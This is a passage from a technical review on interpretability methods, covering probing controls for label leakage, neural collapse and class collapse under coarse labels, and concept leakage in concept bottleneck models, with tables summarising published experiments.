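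A trained network can score below the lower reference, which is the untrained network. A label-only network whose last layer has collapsed to the label would score 67%, below the untrained network, because training removed information that the random weights had preserved. Such a score is meaningful and shouldn't be rounded up to zero. For a network that started from pretrained weights, the pretrained network before label training is a better reference than a random one.

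The upper reference depends on how well the component-supervised network learned its task. If that network recognises bone spurs poorly, a label-only network could match it without encoding them well.

Researchers can check for leftover leakage by shuffling the values of A among images with the same label and retraining the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses an equivalent control on language models. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles the outcomes among states at the same position, and the score of a probe trained on them is subtracted from the original score. With digit images and the AND label, a probe trained on shuffled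 values would still get about 75% over all images from the label alone.

### Decoding what the task did not need

Even without label leakage, an accurate probe might be reading something that the network never needed. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense was useless for the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences 82.2% of the time from a simple network that adds up word vectors, compared with 82.4% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Results were similarly close for whether the subject or object was singular, and for recurrent networks.

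Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained on the full data with random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. But accuracy was still about 61% both for networks whose task made tense useless and for networks trained on ordinary data. The control was slightly imperfect, because the automatic rule for sorting sentences by tense agreed with existing labels only 89% of the time.

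They then built a task in which no information could leak. The network received two strings and had to report whether both started with the same letter, *a* or *b*, which is equivalent to XOR. In one version, they inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. Its presence had nothing to do with the answer, yet probes detected it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well but retained less information about *c*. More powerful probes weren't necessarily more accurate, so the result didn't depend on an unusually strong probe.

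Ravichander and colleagues conclude that networks encode properties incidentally. But they only compare trained networks with each other, so their results don't show whether training added the information or just didn't remove it.

The same question applies to *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019), which trained a network to classify faces by gender. A small classifier could predict race from the network's last hidden layer 62.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the most common race. Gender and race were almost uncorrelated in the data, so label leakage can't explain the gap. Accuracy was nearly as high, at 60.8% to 62.0%, for networks trained on faces of only one race. Song and Shmatikov describe this as learning to recognise race, but these networks may just pass on skin tone from the pixels, and guessing is too weak a baseline to rule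 that out.

A more recent experiment found the opposite. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) trained small networks on sequences of two types of bracket. One group was trained to report the type of the innermost open bracket, and the other only the number of open brackets. Jiang then probed both groups for the bracket type. Counting the brackets seen so far would have predicted the type 75% of the time, so he built a test set in which neither these counts nor the last four symbols gave any information about it.

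| Network | Trained on bracket type | Trained on number of open brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96.1% | 54.3% |
| Mamba | 80.4% | 50.3% |

These are the probe's accuracies in the third of four layers; chance is 50%. In the second group, the property that the networks didn't need was barely decodable, and a nonlinear probe did no better. Without the matched test set, a network that only counted brackets might have seemed to encode their types.

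The results probably disagree because some properties take more computation than others. A single word often indicates the tense of a sentence, and the letter *c* appears directly in the string, so a network can carry these properties forward without further computation. To identify which bracket is still open, it has to track the whole sequence, which it probably won't do unless the task requires it. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) reports that even input properties can be lost. In networks trained on a continuous version of XOR, the first layer's weights compressed the directions irrelevant to the task.

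The left digit is closer to the letter *c*, because its shape is in the pixels and random layers preserve much of it. Decoding it from a label-only network is weak evidence of learning unless the probe is clearly more accurate than a probe on the untrained network. Decoding a component that takes several steps to compute is better evidence. Separate experiments have also tested whether label training keeps or erases finer distinctions within a class.

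### From decodable to used

A within-class probe can show that A is present for reasons unrelated to the label's value, but it can't show that the network uses A to compute the label. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating probe results only as hypotheses about what the network uses, to be confirmed by other methods such as interventions.

The usual intervention removes the direction the probe found and measures how much the network's accuracy falls. Label leakage can spoil this test as well. If a layer encodes only the AND label, a probe for A trained on all images will point along the label's direction. Removing that direction removes the layer's information about the label, and the drop in accuracy looks like proof that the network relied on A. Training the probe only on images in the "not both" class avoids this, because the label doesn't vary there.

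The test can also show no effect when the network does rely on A. Suppose a layer has two copies of A and the probe reads the first. If the output depends on the second, deleting the first doesn't change it. Jiang checked for surviving copies by training a new probe after each deletion, and the new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case he tested. In transformers trained to report bracket depth, deleting one direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third, even though a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. So neither a large drop nor a small one showed whether the network needed the information.

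Jiang's alternative is to keep deleting directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, this removed 71% and 89% of the accuracy above chance, while random deletions removed less than 3%. The random comparison is essential because a deletion can take up most of a layer, as it did in the small transformers trained on bracket depth, where the full deletion removed 93% and random deletions removed 59%. With the AND label, a probe on all images can beat chance on A as long as the label is readable, so the procedure would have to delete the label too. It should therefore run on images that share a label.

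*Decodability is Not Causality* measures how deleting different sets of features changes the answers of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 2024 language model, on questions it had to answer "True" or "False". When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, deleting features that both the probe and the model's output were sensitive to changed 12% of the answers. Deleting the same number of features that only the probe weighted heavily changed 8.5%, and deleting random features changed 1%. This ordering supports a difference between the features a probe reads and those a model uses, but the gap between 12% and 8.5% is modest.

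A component can also be present when a probe for it scores at chance. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained them to stop reconstructing one feature. When the early layer could change, a linear probe's AUROC for that feature fell from 0.87 to 0.51, but more flexible predictors could still detect it. Training only the other 15 outputs also weakened the feature, which suggests that a component could become harder to read from a label-only network just because the network was trained on something else.

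If a linear within-class probe finds nothing, it makes sense to try a nonlinear probe before concluding that the component is gone. The shuffled control is even more important for the nonlinear probe because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns, a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise.

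## Do networks trained on coarse labels keep the finer distinctions?

Some image collections have labels at two levels. CIFAR-100, for example, has 100 classes of small photographs grouped into 20 official superclasses of five classes each, so beavers and dolphins both count as aquatic mammals. Training one network on the coarse classes and another on the fine classes is the closest large-scale version of the comparison between label-only and component-supervised networks. An image belongs to a coarse class if it belongs to any of the fine classes within it, so "dog" is a component of the label "airplane or dog". The AND label also fits this pattern, because it merges three of the four digit combinations into "not both". However, fine classes exclude each other, whereas A and B can both be 1.

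### Neural collapse

There is reason to expect long training to erase fine distinctions. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image networks across three architectures and seven datasets, and continued long after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. In this terminal phase, the error stays near zero, but the loss keeps falling as the networks become more confident.

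During this phase, the last-layer activations for each class converged towards the class mean. The class means moved to equal distances from the overall mean and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible. The output weights lined up with these means, so the networks came to choose the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues named this process neural collapse.

Measuring how far the classes have shrunk takes two matrices. The within-class covariance Σ_W describes how images vary around their own class mean, and the between-class covariance Σ_B describes how the class means vary around the overall mean. With *C* classes, a common summary is:

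NC1 = trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / *C*

Here Σ_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B. It divides by the between-class variance in directions where the class means differ and sets every other direction to zero. NC1 falls to zero as each class shrinks to a single point.

The directions that NC1 ignores can encode a component. In the earlier XOR network, the last hidden layer has one unit for the XOR and one for B. The two class means differ only in the XOR unit, which doesn't vary within a class. The B unit varies a lot within each class, but in a direction that the pseudo-inverse ignores. NC1 is therefore exactly zero, although a linear probe can read B perfectly. The simpler ratio of total within-class to total between-class variance is also worth reporting, because it includes the variation in B and equals 1 for this layer.

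### What strict collapse would remove

If a network's last layer collapsed completely, all images in a coarse class would produce the same activations in that layer, and no probe could tell their fine classes apart. If each coarse class contained two equally common fine classes, a probe could identify the fine class at most 50% of the time, or 20% with five. Similarly, the last layer of a completely collapsed label-only network would contain no information about a component beyond what the label reveals.

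Even if the last layer collapses strictly, earlier layers could still contain the components. A network might detect both digits, compute the AND label from them, and then discard everything except the label. If so, a test for the components would have to examine the earlier layers.

Even a small departure from strict collapse can preserve a component. Suppose a fine-trained network has collapsed to ten equally spaced points and a coarse-trained one to five, with two fine classes at each. Their CKA is √(4/9), or 0.667. If the coarse-trained network then separates the two fine classes at each point, with a tenth of the amplitude that separates the coarse classes, CKA rises only to 0.675, but a linear probe's best accuracy on the fine classes rises from 50% to 100%.

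Real networks vary widely in how far they collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that in the 2020 measurements, within-class variance was about 0.0001 of between-class variance for handwritten digits. For a reduced version of ImageNet, the hardest dataset, within-class variance was larger than between-class variance. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that when classes are balanced, the usual classification loss reaches its lowest possible value at collapse, but that standard training does not enforce collapse.

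### Recovering the fine classes

In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) ran an early version of the comparison with AlexNet. They used WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, to merge ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 127. Of these, 65 were original classes, and the other 62 combined the remaining 935, about 15 each. They found each image's nearest neighbours in a late layer and checked whether these belonged to the same fine class. Accuracy was only about 15% lower than for a network trained on all 1,000 classes.

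The coarse label can't explain much of this, because a guess among 15 fine classes would usually be wrong. Visual similarity might explain more, since even layers with random weights can place similar photographs close together. Huh and colleagues don't report the nearest-neighbour test for an untrained network. They do compare networks on object detection after fine-tuning, where the coarse-trained network scored 55.5, the fine-trained one 58.3 and one that started from random weights 41.3. But fine-tuning can create new features, so the nearest-neighbour test is more relevant.

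Networks trained on much coarser labels keep less of the finer distinctions. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) merged ImageNet into 11 classes, one of which contained 118 kinds of dog. A network trained only on these classes was worse at finding images of the same fine class than a network trained without class labels to treat every image as its own class. But adding the 11 labels to the label-free method raised the share of images whose nearest neighbour had the right fine class from 42.8% to 51.4%. So coarse labels can help a network separate fine classes when another training goal already makes it distinguish individual images.

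In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) looked for fine classes in networks that had collapsed by the usual measures. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained ResNet-18 on the five labels. NC1 fell as expected, and the five class means moved towards equal spacing. But within each pair, images of the same original class remained closer together than images of different classes.

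Yang and colleagues gave the network no fine labels when they measured how much of the original distinction survived. They reduced the last-layer activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and split each pair of classes into two clusters. They then trained a linear probe on the original activations to predict these clusters. After they matched the clusters to class names, the probe classified more than 93% of the test images correctly, compared with the 50% possible from the coarse label alone. This was close to the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes.

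This is strong evidence that fine classes can survive apparent collapse. Random layers are very unlikely to match a fully trained network on photographs, so the result probably reflects learning rather than information left over from the pixels. It also agrees with the CKA example above, where a small remaining difference was enough for a probe to reach perfect accuracy. However, Yang and colleagues found the same fine structure in DenseNet, another image network, but not in VGG, an older design. This structure was also stronger with some learning rates and weight penalties than with others.

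The 93% was measured on test images, where collapse may be weaker than on training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 collapsed on CIFAR-10's training images but not on its test images. Yang and colleagues note, however, that Galanti and colleagues found in 2021 that collapse does extend to test images and new classes. A component comparison should therefore measure collapse on the same images it uses for probes and similarity scores.

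### Merging classes at random

The pairs in the CIFAR-10 experiment have little in common visually, so a network trained to recognise "airplane or dog" almost has to detect airplanes and dogs separately. Members of a natural superclass often share features that are enough to predict the label, so a network can learn the label without detecting each member separately.

Yang and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-100. They trained ResNet-18 on the 20 official superclasses and, for comparison, on 20 superclasses made by merging classes at random. With the official superclasses, the network separated only some of the fine classes. It mixed bicycles and motorcycles together but separated both from buses, pickup trucks and trains. It also mixed crabs and lobsters together, while the other invertebrates in their superclass were more distinct. With random superclasses, the network separated the fine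 classes much better.

This evidence comes from two-dimensional t-SNE plots of a few superclasses, without probe accuracies, so it doesn't show how much information the network had lost about the mixed classes. The comparison also changes two things at once. Randomly merged classes look more different from each other to begin with, and predicting their shared label depends more on detecting each one. Either difference could explain why they stay separate.

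A theoretical result in the same paper suggests that a difference in the inputs can be enough for a network to keep a distinction. Yang and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer on four well-separated clusters of inputs, two for each label. The network could classify the inputs correctly with a single hidden unit that gives both clusters of a label the same activation, so the task doesn't require it to tell them apart. But they prove that gradient descent gives the two clusters clearly different hidden activations. The proof covers a limited number of training steps with fixed output weights, so it doesn't rule out later collapse.

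Another of their experiments shows how strongly the inputs influence the clusters a network forms. They randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two, giving 20 labels with no systematic difference between the halves. The networks first formed ten clusters that matched the original classes. Later training pushed the halves apart, but they remained closer to each other than to other classes.

For components, this suggests that a label-only network is more likely to keep two findings separate if they look different on an image than if they look alike. The evidence is weaker for components that are hard to compute, such as the odd-or-even feature, because their values don't form visible clusters in the input.

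### Class collapse in contrastive training

Supervised contrastive training uses the label to teach the network to give images of the same class similar activations and images of different classes dissimilar ones, rather than to predict the class. Because this pulls all images of a class together, the network is particularly at risk of losing the finer distinctions within a class, which researchers call class collapse.

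Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, trained networks on coarse labels this way, froze them, and fitted linear probes to predict the fine classes. They compared these networks with ones trained by a label-free contrastive method, which gives altered copies of the same image similar activations and separates different images. The table shows the probes' accuracies. The "label alone" column gives the best possible accuracy for a layer that identifies every coarse class perfectly but contains no other information, assuming the fine classes are equally common.

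| Images | Coarse classes | Fine classes | Label alone | Supervised contrastive | Label-free contrastive | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10 | 20% | 51.8% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 100 | 20% | 56.1% | 60.5% | 55.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 10 | 20% | 95.4% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 67 | 200 | 33.5% | 43.9% | 44.9% | 46.1% |

None of the supervised networks collapsed completely, but on CIFAR-10 the label-free network was far better at separating the fine classes. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to CIFAR-10 having only two coarse classes, which makes collapse easier. The digits also had only two, yet training on them preserved almost all of the fine information. One likely reason is the way the classes were merged. The CIFAR-10 labels were "animal" and "vehicle", whose members have much in common, while the digit labels were "below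 5" and "5 or above", which don't correspond to any common shape. Digits are also easy to recognise, even from untrained layers, so we can't isolate the effect of how the classes were merged by comparing these two results.

Chen and colleagues also show why within-class variance is a poor substitute for a probe. A loss can push images of the same class apart without determining which images end up close together. If the images in a class swapped places at random, the variance would stay the same, but the fine classes would be scrambled. Two networks with spread-out classes differed by 35.4 percentage points in their accuracy on the fine classes. The less accurate network was trained without altered copies of the images, which help keep similar images together.

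Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, found a more severe collapse on CIFAR-100. They trained ResNet-18 on the 20 superclasses with a supervised contrastive loss and probed for the 100 fine classes during training. Fine-class accuracy rose for about 200 epochs (passes through the training data), reaching around 80% for some classes. It then fell to a final average of 26.1%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing within the correct superclass. Superclass accuracy never fell, so someone monitoring only that would have missed the decline. Adding a label-free loss raised the final fine-class accuracy to 41.4%.

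Chen and colleagues found 56.1% on the same dataset, much higher than 26.1%. They combined the contrastive loss with an ordinary classification loss and used other methods to discourage overconfident predictions, which may have preserved some distinctions. But the studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Networks trained on the same coarse labels can evidently keep very different amounts of fine information.

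Xue and colleagues also prove that, in a linear model, solutions with the lowest possible supervised contrastive loss can differ in whether they keep the fine classes. All of these solutions give every training image of a coarse class the same output. Some still distinguish fine classes in new images, but the one with the smallest weights does not. They conjecture that gradient descent favours simple solutions and therefore unlearns the fine classes. However, the fine distinction in their model is unrelated to the label, just as fluffiness doesn't help tell dogs from cats in their example. A network should be more likely to keep components that its label depends on, at least in the layers before it computes the label.

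The label-free networks in these comparisons also have a weakness, called feature suppression, in which an easy but irrelevant feature crowds out the one that researchers care about. This resembles what Hermann and Lampinen found in synthetic images. When Xue and colleagues added random bits to pictures of handwritten digits, accuracy on the digits was 61.2% with label-free training and 79.4% with the supervised loss added. A label-free network is therefore not a neutral standard for measuring how much information training on labels has erased.

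### Loss, layer and training length

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, show that whether a mixture of supervised and label-free contrastive losses leads to collapse depends on the label-free share and on a setting called the temperature. Lower temperatures make the loss focus more on the most similar pairs of images. With ten classes and many images per class, the best solution avoids collapse only if the label-free share is above 55% at a temperature of 0.5, or above 80% at 0.9. At the common temperature of 0.1, an equal mixture is enough. The optimum of a purely supervised loss is always collapsed.

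When classes are balanced, collapse is also the optimum for ordinary classification, so the optimum alone doesn't explain why fine classes survived in Yang and colleagues' networks but largely disappeared in Xue and colleagues'. The training method affects how close a network gets to that optimum and what it does with new images. How the classes were merged may also matter, because Yang and colleagues got their clearest result by merging unrelated pairs of classes, while Xue and colleagues used natural superclasses. Training both kinds of network on both kinds of superclass would separate these explanations.

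Within one network, the result can depend on which layer is tested. Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with a small extra network, called a projector, on top. They applied the contrastive loss to the projector's output and removed the projector before testing. With a purely supervised loss, the within-class variance of the projector's output was only 0.014, where the total variance can't exceed 1. Yet linear probes on the layer below averaged 68.0% on 11 other image classification tasks, compared with 69.1% for the best mixture of losses. On a task with 200 bird species, the figures were 36.1% and 38.5%.

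So a layer can still hold plenty of useful information when the output after it has nearly collapsed. These tasks used other images and classes, so they don't directly show that the network kept fine distinctions within its own training classes. The effect also wasn't always small. In a similar experiment, Lee and colleagues probed networks trained on CIFAR-10 for the classes of CIFAR-100, and those with collapsed outputs did worst.

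Training length matters because the fine and coarse structures develop at different times. In Yang and colleagues' networks, the original ten classes formed clusters early and the merged labels later pulled pairs of clusters together, but the fine clusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs. *MahaVar* (2026) notes that complete collapse takes prolonged training after the error reaches zero, although its pattern begins to appear earlier. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) analyses collapse separately from the convergence of the training loss, so the representation may still be changing after the loss levels off. Researchers should probe several saved versions of a label-only network, including one from around when its training error first reaches zero.

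Randomly merged classes would also be a useful control for component comparisons. Researchers could take classes that their architecture can easily distinguish, merge them at random, and train a network on the merged labels, using the same loss and training time as the label-only network. They could then probe the layer they plan to compare for the original classes. If the probe failed, as the VGG result suggests it might, that layer would be losing distinctions that the network had almost certainly detected in earlier layers. If a component were then missing from the same layer of the label-only network, that would be poor evidence that the network never learned it.

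## Are component-supervised networks and concept bottlenecks sound references?

The comparison assumes that the reference network has learned the components and that its activations contain little else. If the reference has learned something else instead, a label-only network can score low even though it detects the components properly. A label-only network can also score high without detecting the components if the reference's activations carry the label too. Researchers have found most of the problems in concept bottleneck models, even though these seem like the cleanest reference because one of their layers has a named unit for each component.

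### Building a concept bottleneck

Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one unit per component and training each unit to match its component. The layers up to that point form the component predictor, and the layers after it form the label predictor. The three training methods differ in what the label predictor learns from:

- In independent training, it learns from the true component values and receives predicted values only when the finished model is used.
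- In sequential training, the component predictor trains first, and the label predictor then learns from its predictions.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once, so errors on the label also change the component predictor.

With independent or sequential training, the component predictor never receives the label. It is simply a component-supervised network with another network attached.

The values passed to the label predictor can be hard or soft. Hard values are a yes or no for each component. Soft values are probabilities, or the unbounded scores (logits) from which the network computes them.

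One reason to use such a model as a reference is that it predicts the components well. On the bird photographs, which have 112 attributes, the bottlenecks got 3.1 to 3.4% of the attributes wrong, compared with 9.3% for linear probes on the label-only network. Researchers can also correct a predicted component by hand and see whether the label changes as it should. On the knee X-rays, replacing two predicted components with their true values cut the typical grading error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a jointly trained model that gave the components too little weight, replacing all the predictions with true values made the grades slightly worse, evidently because the label predictor relied on something else in the component units.

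### Concept leakage

The extra information is called concept leakage. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model with units for "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs both have. The model could give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats and do the reverse for dogs. It would still predict both components correctly, and the label predictor could tell the animals apart by comparing the two probabilities.

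The same trick works with the digits and the XOR label. Suppose joint training produces these soft scores:

| A | B | XOR | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Rounding the scores always gives the correct values of A and B. However, the two scores add up to more than 1.3 exactly when the XOR is 1, so a linear output can compute the label from them, which it can't do from the true values. This leakage raises the CKA of the wrong network, which encodes only the XOR, from 0 with the true values to 0.42 with these scores. It also lowers the CKA of the right network, which encodes A and B equally, from 1 to 0.66.

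Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage on the knee X-rays by training bottlenecks with only one component. They compared each bottleneck with an oracle, a model that received only the true value of that component. If a bottleneck passes on only its component, it shouldn't predict the grade much better than the oracle. The table averages their results over the ten components.

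| Model | Typical grading error, one component | Typical grading error, all ten components |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The joint bottlenecks did almost as well with one component as with all ten, so the single unit must have carried a lot of other information about the grade. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that the sequential and independent bottlenecks performed much like the oracle. That is roughly true, but the sequential bottleneck's error was lower than the oracle's for nine of the ten components and equal for the tenth. A small amount of leakage would explain this.

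### Leakage without training on the label

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training does leak information. They trained a component predictor to report whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that contained neither. The true values were therefore always "no" and gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A label predictor trained on the component predictor's soft scores still distinguished odd from even digits with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

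This is possible because a soft score reflects how far an image is from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Two images that are both clearly "not a 4" can still get different scores, and these differences preserve some of the variation among the images. In this experiment, the score for "4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most, and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

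The components don't have to be meaningful. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of pixel values, and each component recorded which side of a boundary an image fell on. They then predicted whether images of 0, 1, 6 and 7 showed an even digit.

| Number of random components | Accuracy from true (hard) values | Accuracy from predicted (soft) values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
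| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

With 100 random components, the soft values gave an accuracy fairly close to the 99% of a similar network that received the pixels. Even the hard values gave 78%, so a long list of yes-or-no answers can carry plenty of information about a label even if none of them was chosen to explain it.

Leakage is less of a problem for a similarity score when the component predictor is trained without the label than when it is trained jointly with the label predictor. Training on the components alone doesn't reward encoding the label, and the hidden layers would keep general information about the image anyway. Floors from untrained networks and networks trained on unrelated targets help to account for that general information, but not for label information that joint training has added to the reference.

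Opsahl and Antun demonstrated leakage in another way. For 57.4% of the test images, they could alter a bird photograph slightly so that a bottleneck model predicted a different species but the same 112 attributes. Since the model's label depends only on its attribute scores, the alterations must have moved those scores without pushing any across the threshold. A model that passed on only the thresholded values would always predict the same species from the same attributes.

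### Measuring what leaks

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. Task leakage occurs when a predicted component carries more information about the label than the true component does. Inter-concept leakage occurs when a predicted component carries more information about other components than the true values share with each other.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score for each kind of leakage in four types of bottleneck model. The scores are averages over components or pairs of components, and both are zero if nothing leaks.

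| Model | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Concept embedding models represent each component with a vector instead of one number, which leaves more room for other information. ProbCBM and ECBM are two other variants. ECBM's leakage scores are near zero because it predicts the label from the image, so the label information doesn't have to pass through the components. A low leakage score therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of the network contains no label information. These results come from one training run per model, on automatically discovered components, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

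Information measures also don't show how much leakage affects CKA. In the XOR example, the score for A has a different value for each of the four combinations, so it carries 1 bit about the XOR, while the true value of A carries none. If the label shifted the scores by only 0.01 instead of 0.4, they would still carry 1 bit, but the XOR-only network's CKA would drop from 0.42 to about 0.0001. Conversely, a unit that makes mistakes about its own component loses information about the label, and this loss can hide a leak of similar size.

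Estimating information from real activations is also difficult. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz et al., 2025) proposes an information-based measure and tests it on synthetic data. The measure followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate it. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, was the most reliable.

Other measures use prediction accuracy instead of bits. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) introduces one of these, the oracle impurity score. Researchers predict the true value of every component from every unit and record the AUROCs in a table. They make a second table by predicting from the components' true values instead of the units, then measure the overall difference between the two tables. The second table is needed because real components are often correlated, so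 one can predict another without any leakage.

Mahinpei and colleagues trained a joint bottleneck on three independent components, where the label was 1 if at least two were present. Each unit predicted its own component almost perfectly. It also predicted each of the other two with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.67, although independent components should give 0.5. The oracle impurity score for these results is about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

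The niche impurity score, from the same 2023 paper, accounts for information spread over several units. For each component, researchers exclude the units most closely related to it and try to predict the component from the rest. They average the result over all components and over different cut-offs for "closely related". A score of 0.5 means the remaining units provide no information about the components, and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a score of 1 as a sign that component information is dispersed across many units.

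*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures the effect on the label directly by training one linear classifier to predict the label from the first few true components and another to predict it from the model's predictions of those components. The leakage score is the second classifier's average advantage over the first as more components are added, with any disadvantage counted as zero. This is close to the oracle test by Margeloiu and colleagues and is probably the most useful check for a reference, because it tests for the label specifically.

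### Attempts to stop the leak

*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says sequential training mitigates leakage because the component predictor is trained separately from the label. The experiment with 4s and 5s shows that leakage still occurs even though training no longer rewards it.

Making the units uncorrelated isn't enough either. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, which aligns directions in a layer with the components and removes the correlations between those directions. They could still predict any of three components from any of the directions. Uncorrelated values can still depend on each other in more complicated ways. For example, the XOR of two independent random bits is uncorrelated with either bit but fully determined by both.

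Hard values are a more effective remedy. Havasi and colleagues compared them with soft values on the bird photographs, counting the components as correct only if the model got all 112 right. A larger λ gives the components more weight in joint training.

| Model | All 112 components correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
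| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 named the species well but hardly ever got every component right. Koh and colleagues reported an average error of only 3.1% with the same λ. The two results are consistent because 3.1% of 112 components is an average of between three and four mistakes per photograph, so average error can be low even if nearly every image has some wrong values.

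The increase from 48.1% to 68.0% is weaker evidence for hard values. The component predictors in the soft independent model and the hard model have the same training objective, so leakage can't explain the gap. The gap may exist because Havasi and colleagues trained the hard model for 150 epochs and the soft ones for 60. On their other dataset, hospital records, the two models' component predictors were equally accurate.

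The autoregressive version predicts the components one at a time and uses the earlier predictions as inputs for the later ones. This helps it learn, for example, that an animal with scales won't have fur. But this also makes the model a worse reference, because a component's predicted value may come from the other components instead of from the image.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) proposes obtaining soft values without leaked information by running the network repeatedly with different units randomly switched off. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the information bottleneck, a principle for keeping information about a target while compressing everything else, to separate two properties of a representation. A representation is sufficient if it retains all the information about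 a component, and minimal if it contains nothing else. Ordinary component training rewards sufficiency but not minimality. The paper describes hard values as an ad hoc way of limiting the extra information.

An ideal reference would be both sufficient and minimal, but the hidden layers before a bottleneck may not be, even if the bottleneck is. Rounding the component scores doesn't change the activations in those earlier layers, which are the ones researchers usually compare with a label-only network.

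### Correct components for the wrong reason

A reference can also predict the components accurately without detecting them. Suppose the two digits match in 95% of the training images. A network that reads only the right digit will then get A right 95% of the time. If the test images have the same correlation, this network will appear to detect the left digit, and a label-only network that detects only the right digit will closely resemble the reference for the left digit. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that high component accuracy can come from such correlations if the validation images share them.

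Researchers can check for this by measuring the reference's accuracy on images where the digits differ. In the example, accuracy would be 95% overall but zero on those images. Training the reference on balanced combinations would prevent the problem, if the data contain enough images of each.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) uses a different test: it changes parts of the input and measures how the component predictions respond. In the digit task, changing the right-hand digit should not affect the prediction for A. The paper compared networks of different depths on a synthetic dataset with two objects. The oracle and niche impurity scores showed no impurity in any network, although some networks relied on the wrong region more than others. Impurity scores can't detect this because they compare only the predicted and true values, which can match even when the network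 uses the wrong part of the image.

Margeloiu and colleagues looked for the relevant regions with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the entire bird, and for "leg colour", none of the three methods they tried highlighted the leg. The result was similar for joint and independent training, so keeping the label out of the component predictor didn't solve the problem. But saliency maps are unreliable, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

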